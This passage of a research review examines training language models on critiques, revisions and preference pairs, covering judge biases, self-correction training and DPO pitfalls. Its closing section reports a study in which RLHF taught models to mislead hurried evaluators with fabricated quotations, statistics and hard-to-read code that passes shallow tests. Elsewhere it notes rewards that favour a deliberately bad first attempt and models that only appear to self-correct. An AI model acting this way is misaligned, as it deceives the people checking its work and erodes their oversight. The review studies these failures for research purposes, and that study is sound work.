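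Feedback helped in every setting, but the judge often failed to reward the improved answer. In the 205 planted cases with the large model, it chose the fixed version about 112 times and the faulty one 80 times, and called the rest ties. If a developer turned these verdicts into preference pairs, 80 pairs would teach a model to prefer the faulty answer. With real complaints and the large model, about 73 pairs would favour the fixed version and 135 the unfixed one, so on balance the training would teach the wrong preference.

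Across all the planted cases, the judge preferred the large model's revisions made without feedback to those made with it, by 37.8% to 27.2%. Anyone who looked only at that comparison would conclude that user feedback makes answers worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers found such feedback unhelpful.

### Did the judge see the fault?

The judge may have detected the fault but given more weight to the other version's polish, or it may have missed the fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues favour the first explanation and conclude that the judge is biased towards style. When they had a model classify the changes, the revisions made with feedback had a larger share of changes to facts, completeness and logic, and a smaller share to tone, length and layout.

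Another of their experiments combined the repair with general improvement. They took the revisions the large model had made without feedback and had the model revise them again, either with the comment or without it. In 123 cases, only the version revised with the comment fixed the fault. The judge chose that version 34.2% of the time over the other, which had gone through two rounds of general improvement.

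However, taste alone doesn't explain the results well. When the planted fault was the only difference between two answers, the same judge chose the original 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of fault. Its preference for the large model's revisions without feedback was far weaker, at about 1.4 wins for each loss. If the judge had weighed the fault against this preference, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the fixed version should still have won dozens of times for each loss, but it won only 1.4 times. More likely, the judge overlooked many of the faults once the two texts also differed in many other places.

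The 205 cases were harder than average, since the large model had failed to fix them by itself, but their difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The judge failed to pick the fixed version in 93 of these cases, whereas it failed to pick the original over the faulty copy fewer than 50 times across all the planted faults.

Another result suggests that the judge had missed the faults. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of the small model's revisions in which only one fixed the fault. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for faults it could fix only with feedback. A human comment is most valuable when it names an error that the model wouldn't have found, but a similar model seems least likely to give credit for fixing those errors. A stronger judge helps. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 80.9% of the small model's pairs overall, while the small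 model was right on only 67.6% when it judged its own revisions.

All these judges are models, and so was the checker that decided which revisions had worked. People who reviewed a sample of its decisions agreed with it well on planted faults (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on real ones (0.24). The 34% for real complaints is weak evidence, because some of the revisions counted as repairs may not have fixed the fault. The human annotators also couldn't rule out that a revision had broken something else, in which case the judge might have been right to reject it. They found it very difficult to compare the long answers, so human judges might not have done much better.

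### What human raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less.

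In a second experiment, the researchers had models answer in an assertive or a cautious tone and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Part of this may be harmless, since good answers may also sound more confident. But it suggests that raters could prefer a confident, less accurate draft to an honest revision. If a reviewer replaces a confident wrong date with "the report gives two different dates", a rater who doesn't check the report may well prefer the draft.

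The models in those experiments are now old, but the problem doesn't seem limited to them or to English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) states this finding in its title.

Formatting has a measurable but smaller connection with people's choices. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 contests on a French website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Of the five formatting features it covers, bold type had the strongest association with winning. The association for lists was 16.8% when considered alone and 6.6% after accounting for the other features. Correcting for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models, but the new ratings still correlated at 0.985 with the old ones. These are only associations, and a well-organised answer may deserve its votes.

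Some model judges favour formatting much more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people, one of them the first author, compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the one with headings, bullet points and bold type 57% of the time. Four of five model judges chose it almost every time. Two people are too few to establish the size of the gap. Biases also differ between models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested model judges in several languages, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did.

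Presentation may also affect how people judge critiques. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read two sets of critiques, one by a person and one by an AI system, that identified ableist wording, explained the problem and suggested a correction. Sentence by sentence, participants agreed with both sets about equally, but 43.9% preferred the AI system's set overall, while 23.4% preferred the person's. The researchers attribute this preference to the AI system's style and structure, which is plausible, though the ratings don't isolate the cause.

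Asking raters about specific qualities can reveal disagreements that an overall preference hides. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had polished, especially for clarity and excitement. They disagreed about trustworthiness, with some strongly favouring the polished versions and others the originals.

### What makes a critique useful

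Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, damaged good human critiques in three ways and measured how each affected training. The task was to describe short videos in detail. A model drafted a caption, a trained annotator wrote a critique, and a model revised the caption. This produced about 20,000 records, most of which the researchers used for training.

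They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage one property of the critiques at a time. For the critique "the man is wearing black, not white", the inaccurate version changed black to blue, and the unconstructive version said only that the man wasn't wearing white. Gemini made critiques incomplete by removing a correction that the caption needed.

The table shows how a small video model performed after fine-tuning with each kind of critique. The scores for captions and critiques measure overlap in wording with human-approved references, on a scale from 0 to 100. The middle column shows how often the model scored the revised caption above the draft; guessing would get 50%.

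| Critiques used in training | Captions | Preferring revision to draft | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, after a second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| By Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| By Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

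Inaccurate critiques did the most harm and were barely more useful than critiques by a model that hadn't seen the video. A model trained on the revised captions without any critiques scored 12.0 on captions, so damaged critiques added little or nothing to the caption score.

In this experiment, when a critique left out a correction, the model was only slightly better than chance at recognising the improved caption. Of the experiment's results, this one matters most for hidden errors, because a critique can be accurate and constructive but still incomplete. For example, a reviewer might correct a summary's opening and date but miss the error in its conclusion.

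The order of harm may depend on how severe each treatment was, since a wrong colour and a missing correction aren't errors of the same size. Overlap in wording also partly measures style, because a model can score higher by learning the annotators' phrasing. The middle column is less affected by this problem, and it has the largest differences.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment supports the value of constructive comments, although it involved no training. The small model's repair rate rose by about 32 points when the comment explained the fix, 17 when it only named the problem, and 10 when it only said the answer was wrong.

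### Scoring the repair separately

One remedy is to judge separately whether the revision fixed the fault identified in the critique and which version reads better. A developer could then use style only to choose between versions that fixed the fault. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes training data of this kind for grammar correction. For each of 2,400 pairs of corrections, the data show whether each version resolved each error and, separately, which version three model judges preferred.

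The best evidence for this remedy comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised repairs when it was shown the user's comment, but often failed to reward them when it compared two versions without the comment. On planted faults, people mostly agreed with the model's decisions about what had been fixed. A critique can therefore be used both to guide a revision and to test it.

But a revision can follow a critique closely without being very good. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) compared how scientists and GPT-4 revised papers in response to peer reviewers' comments. GPT-4 reused the comment's wording in 48% of its edits, compared with 4% for the scientists. The scientists' edit was more technical in 38% of the pairs of edits, and GPT-4's in 12%. Still, 94% of GPT-4's edits did exactly what the reviewer had asked, compared with 68% of those by the scientists, some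 of whom argued instead that the reviewer was wrong. A check that measured only compliance would have scored GPT-4's edits higher. Newer models may write better revisions, but the check would have the same weakness.

Judges using detailed scoring guides can also miss serious errors. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a test based on a Polish exam in public procurement law. A model judge was given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examiners had scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The review also describes a study in which comparing answers in pairs ranked them by quality almost perfectly, while scoring them with a guide barely recovered the order. It therefore seems safer to use a separate check to filter answers before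 comparing them than to replace the comparison with it.

Telling a judge to consider only the truth doesn't remove its other biases. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges favoured whichever response came first, even when asked about truthfulness. When the responses swapped places, the judges kept the same verdict on truthfulness 61.9% of the time, compared with 70.3% for overall quality. Running each comparison in both orders would at least expose the unstable verdicts.

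### Critiques that must produce the final text

Cen and colleagues had annotators test their critiques of captions, which kept them from settling for vague ones. A model revised the caption by following the critique, and the annotator read the result. If the caption was still wrong, the annotator had to improve the critique and try again. This also avoids the problem NVIDIA had with editors who ignored the critiques, because no second person writes the revision.

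In a small comparison, the researchers found that having people check captions while a model did the writing was faster and more accurate than having people edit captions by hand. They think people do better when they can concentrate on checking. A second annotator then reviewed each record. Annotators earned a bonus if the reviewer found no mistakes, and reviewers earned one for each valid correction. The second check coincided with a gain in the trained model's performance at recognising the better caption, from 73.1% to 89.8%.

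This quality was expensive to achieve. The researchers accepted about 3% of more than 600 applicants, all with experience in fields such as filmmaking, and gave them a month of paid training. The task also suited the method because everything the caption had to describe was on the screen. The process stops when the annotator and the reviewer find nothing more to correct, so an error that both miss would still pass.

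## Training experiments: what models learn from revisions

By 2023, researchers had trained models on critiques and revisions with good results. Later experiments, in which models usually made the corrections, showed side effects. A trained model may hardly change a draft, or may say it has corrected an answer that is still wrong. Training on preference pairs that differ by only a few words can even make the model less likely to produce the corrected text.

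### Two early successes

In Scheurer and colleagues' method, Imitation learning from Language Feedback, a model writes a draft for each prompt and a person comments on it. A second model uses the comment to write several revisions, and a model judge picks the one that follows the comment best. SFT then trains the first model to write the chosen revision from the prompt alone. Its new drafts can go through the same steps.

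The researchers ran one round on summaries of Reddit posts, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Annotators commented on 5,000 summaries, naming the most important shortcoming in each. The trained model improved steadily with the number of comments, and at every dataset size it did at least about as well as a model trained on summaries the annotators wrote themselves. When the researchers also used a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, evaluators preferred the result to an annotator's summary 50.8% of the time. The annotators' summaries were a high standard, since people preferred them to the original Reddit ones 72% of the time.

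The way the method picks revisions leaves a gap, however. Ideally it would pick the revision with the highest quality $R$. Since nobody can measure that directly, the researchers asked a model whether each revision followed the comment and used

$$R\approx\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

A reviewer allowed to point out only one fault in the example summary would choose the incorrect date. A revision that corrects the date then gets full marks, even if the opening is still clumsy and the conclusion is still wrong.

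The judge also wasn't very good at the narrower task of choosing among revisions. Its choice beat a randomly chosen revision 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Longer summaries may have covered more of the post, or may just have looked more thorough.

In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) had people write the revisions as well as the critiques for 1,000 answers. Each revision had to address every point in its critique and change nothing else, and a second annotator checked the work. The researchers then fine-tuned the open model Falcon-40B-Instruct on the complete records, including the critiques and revisions, so that it learned to criticise and revise drafts.

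With GPT-4 as the judge, revisions of ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions won 56.6% of comparisons with the originals after one round and 65.9% after five, counting ties as half a win. With human judges, the first-round figure was 58.2%. The standard error for 80 questions can be as large as 5.6 points, so GPT-4's first-round figure is compatible with no improvement. The five-round figure is harder to attribute to chance.

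On a different but overlapping set of 486 prompts, human judges preferred a model trained on drafts, critiques and revisions to one trained on revisions alone 64% of the time. They preferred a model trained on drafts and revisions, without critiques, to the revisions-only model 58.5% of the time. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a draft to improve, and a smaller part from the critique.

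The trained model was good at following critiques but worse at writing them. On 551 answers with known faults, ChatGPT rated the model's revisions 4.9 out of 5 for how fully they followed a given critique. The model's own critiques scored 3.5 for covering faults of clarity but only 2.9 for covering errors of fact or logic. Jin and colleagues suspect that the base model lacked the knowledge to find such errors. The training data may also have contributed, because the human critiques were mostly about relevance, completeness and clarity.

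### Learning to leave the draft alone

Other models trained on corrections learned to change almost nothing. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it to correct any error and try again, without revealing whether there was one. Models wrote all the corrections in the training data, and the researchers knew the right answers, so the experiment tests the training methods and not the habits of human editors.

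The researchers built two datasets for SFT. One contained the model's own successful corrections, and the other paired a wrong answer with a separately written right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. In the table below, the last two columns are shares of all problems, and SCoRe is the researchers' own method.

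| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, with right answers added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with right answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
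| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SFT on paired answers raised second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 54.2%, almost entirely because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems it fixed rose by less than one percentage point. When the researchers added right answers to this dataset, second attempts stopped changing the outcome of any problem.

The edit distances support the same conclusion. The untrained model sometimes rewrote much of its first attempt, while the fine-tuned models mostly made small edits or none. NVIDIA's editor model had the same problem, even with critiques.

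SFT on paired answers made the model better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own. In programming, similar training raised the success rate at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. When the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second.

Human edits can have this problem too. Reviewers correct drafts from whichever model the developer has at the time, and training on those corrections changes the mistakes the next model makes. A developer who collects edits once and reuses them for years trains each new model to fix the errors of earlier models.

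RL uses the model's own current attempts, so it avoids the mismatch. But ordinary RL on both attempts also produced a model that seldom changed its answers. A model can score well on the training problems by learning to correct a poor first attempt, or by learning to get the first attempt right and then repeat it. The second strategy works just as well on problems the model has practised, but it doesn't teach the model to correct its mistakes.

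SCoRe makes the second way less attractive, in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and imposes a strong penalty if the first attempt drifts from the original model's behaviour. This teaches the model to treat the two attempts differently. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total, apart from the usual penalty for drifting, is

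$$r_1+r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1).$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right both times, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. In principle, a model could increase its reward by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it. There is no sign of this on the mathematics problems, where first-attempt accuracy rose to 60%.

Both the first stage and the bonus helped. With the full method, the second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first. The gain fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Kumar and colleagues' model still fixed only about one in seven of its wrong answers in mathematics. It did much better on programs, where accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

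Small models may need a different remedy. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had not yet been trained in correction, wrote programs and then tried to correct them. Of its incorrect second programs, 93% were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini.

SCoRe's first stage failed on this model, and the reward fell to zero. Cho and colleagues think the penalty meant to keep the first program from changing also kept the second from changing, because the two were nearly identical. To test this, they fine-tuned the model to write second programs that differed from the first before running SCoRe, and the training no longer collapsed.

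Their own method drops the special penalty. It scores each program by the share of tests it passes and gives a reward of $0.5\,r_1+(r_2-r_1)$. They report gains of 35.8% and 27.7% over earlier methods on two programming benchmarks. But the formula simplifies to $r_2-0.5\,r_1$, so a program that fails every test and then passes them all still gets twice the reward of one that passes them all both times. The incentive to start badly remains, even if it did no visible harm.

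### Learning the appearance of correction

A model that changes its answer more often isn't necessarily better at correcting its mistakes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the examples, each of which goes off topic, marks the mistake with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and then gives a proper answer. The training loss covered only the text from the correction onwards, so the model wasn't trained to go off topic.

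The researchers altered the model's internal activations while it was answering, which pushed it towards an unrelated subject. The more correction examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted its answer, but the share of restarts that improved on the first attempt stayed flat. The model had learned when to say it was correcting itself without getting better at correcting its answers.

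The interference continued throughout the second attempt, which may have limited its quality. McKenzie and colleagues also tried only one model and one training recipe, and they don't claim that fine-tuning can never teach effective correction.

Another experiment with the same base model had a much more encouraging result. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed an identical error either in a model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3". Models often correct this when it comes from the user but let it stand when it appears in their own answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

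$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own answer}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}.$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, in which a model notices mistakes while solving a problem, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

A ratio like this can shrink just because accuracy on the user's errors gets worse, but the model did recover from more of its own errors. On school mathematics problems, its blind spot was 97.1% before training, so it reached the right answer after at most 3% of the errors in its own text. After training, it did so 36.3% of the time. Nearly all the traces were about subjects other than mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of checking.

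The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. The share of errors a model corrects is the share it tries to correct, multiplied by its success rate when it tries. Tsui chose errors that the model could often fix once it tried. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no training. Under those conditions, more attempts produce more right answers. McKenzie and colleagues measured the success rate separately and kept disturbing the model while it tried. Their training also raised the overall share of successful corrections, but only because the model tried more often. The training examples also differed, since Tsui's came from models solving problems and McKenzie and colleagues' followed a script.

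Models catch ordinary errors less often than the ones Tsui planted. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A habit of checking won't help much with the mistakes they missed unless the model also has new information, such as a critique.

Human revisions give a model little practice at checking because they leave out the original error. A summary revised to fix a wrong date, for example, contains only the correct date. Tsui counted words that can signal a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in five popular SFT datasets and found that the typical example had none. To teach a model to correct errors, developers have to include the draft and the critique in the training text too.

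### DPO on nearly identical pairs

Small corrections cause a different problem in preference pairs, because text that the draft and the revision share mostly cancels out of DPO's loss. If the reviewer corrects a wrong date by changing one token, DPO trains almost entirely on the relative odds of the old and new tokens at that position.

Those odds can improve while the correction becomes rarer. Suppose the model originally gives the right date a probability of 0.2 and the wrong date 0.3, and after training gives them 0.1 and 0.05. The odds of the right date over the wrong one have risen from 2 to 3 to 2 to 1, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.64. But the model now writes the right date half as often. The total probability of all other tokens has risen from 0.5 to 0.85, and no reviewer has looked at any of them. They might include a third date, or the start of a vague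 phrase such as "in recent years".

This can happen because a model computes every token's probability from the same internal vector. It compares that vector with one for each token in its vocabulary, and a closer match makes the token more likely. Training on a pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

In a simplified example, the vectors are positions on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector by −1 − (−2) = 1. Each token's score changes by its position times that movement, so "Never" loses 2, "No" loses 1 and "Yes" gains 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the only score that rises is that of "Yes", which has the opposite meaning.

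Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. The shift was sometimes harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability mostly moved to other spellings of "yes".

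In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Pal and colleagues had analysed pairs that differ by a single token earlier in 2024, in *Smaug*, and had added a term to the loss to keep the preferred response likely. Razin and colleagues found that the number of changed words isn't a reliable warning sign. What identified the harmful pairs was how similar the two responses looked to the model itself. With $S'$ and $S$ as the sums of the model's internal vectors over the revision and the draft, their score is

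$$S'\cdot S-\lVert S'\rVert^2 .$$

Pairs with higher scores are more dangerous to train on. The score is near zero for almost identical texts and strongly negative for unrelated ones. It can rise above zero if the draft's sum points the same way as the revision's but is longer, which might happen when a reviewer only deletes text. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented most of the damage to refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term.

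Theoretical results give little reason to expect DPO to correct itself with more training. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a very flexible model and pairs in which no response appears twice, the loss can reach its minimum when the rejected responses have almost no probability and the preferred ones have only slightly more. Nearly everything the model writes may then come from outside the training data. Raising $\beta$ slows the approach to such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

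They also analysed a toy model that ignores word order, in which the preferred text loses probability faster the more similar it is to the rejected text. The lost probability goes to texts that keep repeating the word that most distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected one. Real language models are much more complicated, but this result resembles, and may help explain, the endless repetition that Misra and colleagues saw in their DPO models.

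Work from 2025 suggests that the problem usually builds up across a dataset. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely, as intended. With many related pairs, the steps interfered with one another and could make the preferred response less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell across a test set, and links this to how similar the two responses often are.

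### When minimal revisions were the best data

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that lightly revised drafts make good preference pairs, at least with the right loss, although the results above suggest otherwise. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and GPT-4-turbo revise each answer as lightly as possible. For comparison, they built pairs from two Llama answers, from two answers by other models, and from a Llama answer and a fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo.

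They trained Llama on each set with several losses, including a new one, APO-zero, that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The table gives the best improvement, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Preferred response | SFT | DPO | APO-zero |
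|---|---|---|---|
| Light revision of Llama's answer | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 |
| Better of two Llama answers | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 |
| Better of two answers by other models | −1.95 / 2.85 | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 |
| Fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo | 2.45 / 5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |

The most useful comparison is between the first and last rows, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response in both. Training on its light revisions improved the model with every loss shown, but training on its fresh answers made the model worse with DPO and APO-zero, presumably because those answers differed from Llama's in many ways unrelated to correctness.

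The advantage of revisions over Llama's own answers is less certain, because it was 3 points on the June questions but 0.6 on the August ones. DPO's result on revisions also varied, from 0.55 to 5.05, so judging by the June result alone would make DPO look worse on revisions than it is.

APO-zero's loss for a pair, in the notation used for DPO earlier, is

$$-\sigma\bigl(\beta\,g(x,y')\bigr)+\sigma\bigl(\beta\,g(x,y)\bigr).$$

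At the start of training, the loss treats shared text exactly as DPO does, because the two terms have equal slopes and cancel. Later, the slopes can differ. If $\beta g$ has fallen to −5 for the draft and −1 for the revision, the slopes are about 0.007 and 0.197, so the upward push on the revision is roughly 30 times as strong as the downward push on the draft. In DPO, the two pushes always have the same strength and fade together.

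This helps keep the revision likely, but it removes one of DPO's advantages. The remaining push applies to every word of the revision, including words the reviewer never checked. If the revised summary still has the wrong conclusion, APO-zero will start to make that conclusion more likely, much as SFT does.

### When a small edit helps and when it harms

These results conflict less when we consider the sizes of the edits. GPT-4-turbo's "minimal" revisions differed from the drafts by an average of 1,108 characters, and two independent Llama answers differed by only slightly more, 1,258. In one published example, the revision corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three, but also adds praise of the city as a culinary capital. Edits like these are much larger than changing one date in a summary. The experiment shows that related answers make better pairs than unrelated ones, but not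 how well one-word corrections would work.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tried to measure how much of the difference between two responses is wanted. Their score for a pair is

$$\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1},$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the preferred response's lead according to a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference in log-probability under the original model. A high score means a clear gain in quality for little change in text.

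When small models were trained with DPO on many sets of pairs, the average score of each set had a correlation of 0.59 with the resulting gain on AlpacaEval. The correlation was −0.51 for edit distance alone, so smaller differences tended to go with better results, and 0.43 for the lead in reward model score alone. Training on the highest-scoring pairs from an existing pool of answers also improved on the original datasets.

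In one of their worst datasets, the preferred answer always came from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. Training on it lowered Llama-3.2-1B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.2% to 10.3%. The paired answers differed in large, unwanted ways (the stronger model used more emojis, for example), and the trained models picked up such features. Training on pairs of Llama's own answers instead raised the win rate to 22.8%.

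The score can also be misleading, though. Its numerator comes from a reward model, so correcting a wrong date scores about zero if the reward model doesn't penalize the error. If the reward model gives a smoother phrase a higher reward, a one-word polish scores very highly because the denominator is tiny. The average pair in Huang and Goyal's datasets differed by 339 to 542 tokens, so their correlation is weak evidence about such small edits.

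A small edit is most likely to help when the changed words contain the improvement and the model represents the two versions differently. For example, changing "take it every four hours" to "take it every four hours as needed" adds only two words but greatly changes the meaning. A developer can use a score like Razin and colleagues' to check whether a particular model represents the two versions differently.

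Training on small edits is safer when the loss also keeps the probability of the revision from falling. Misra and colleagues got their best summaries with one such loss, a combination of DPO and SFT.

Keeping the revision's likelihood up is a mistake, however, if the model already writes better answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually score 9 out of 10, trained on a pair of responses that deserve 8 and 6. They designed a second loss, APO-down, that lowers the likelihood of both responses but lowers the rejected one's more. It gave the best results on answers by other models, most of which were weaker than Llama, and the worst on GPT-4-turbo's revisions. An old human revision that improved a 2023 model's draft may be worse than what a model trained in 2026 already writes.

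The usual training statistics would not show much of this damage, since the loss and the gap between the two responses both look normal. A developer can find it by holding some records out of training and checking the model's probabilities at the point the reviewer corrected. If the right date and the wrong date have both become less likely, the next step is to read what the model now writes there.

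## Experiments with errors the reviewer cannot easily see

A developer who reads a trained model's answers can miss the same errors that the reviewers missed. Researchers therefore choose tasks where they know the right answer but the reviewer lacks the time, text or skill to find it. They count how many errors reviewers let through, train a model on reviewers' judgments or a stand-in for them, and count again. The first count shows how often correction fails, and the second shows whether training has made the remaining errors harder to find. The study of physicians and planted errors included only the first count.

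Whether an error is hidden depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who skips the appendix would find the wrong conclusion with another half hour. Another might read the appendix and still need a colleague or a model to point out that one of its tables contradicts the summary. If the summary ends with a forecast for 2040, nobody available can check it, and neither extra time nor good assistance would help much.

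An experiment can't include an error that nobody can find, because someone has to mark the answers. Researchers imitate that case by giving a model a much less capable supervisor.

### Training a model to satisfy hurried evaluators

The best-known experiment on lack of time comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a score based on people's judgments. In one task, a small Llama 2 model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had the whole passage but only three minutes. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

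The evaluators were reasonably skilled. Most of the 35 who judged answers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the ten who judged programs were students with experience in Python. Those who judged answers earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for an incorrect one. The answer keys came from readers with no time limit for the answers, and from an average of 34 tests per problem for the programs.

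RL needs far more verdicts than people can give, so the researchers trained on automatic substitutes. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' responses. For programs, they first watched how people checked them and found that people wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. They therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this crude rule (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), and nearly as strongly as with one another (0.63).

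The table compares real evaluators' verdicts before and after training. The last column covers only items that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
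| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After training, evaluators approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers to questions, whereas random guessing would have approved about half.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in their mistakes. The increase was also widespread, affecting 71% to 90% of evaluators depending on the setting.

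Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the remaining errors misled evaluators much less often than after the original training. RL therefore doesn't inevitably make mistakes more convincing; the cause here was rewarding what evaluators would approve.

### What the models learned to do

One question was about the effects of open access, the practice of making research papers free to read. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about costs. Afterwards, it defended the same answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also argued more consistently, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed its error.

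The programs changed in a similar way. Faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas faulty programs from the trained model could pass all of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program got past the evaluator. The trained model also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators couldn't follow the code and had to rely on their few tests. It also wrote less code that crashes on unusual inputs, a fault evaluators tended to look for first.

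Nobody intended this superficial fix. The evaluators knew some common signs of a faulty program, and training removed those signs more effectively than it removed the faults.

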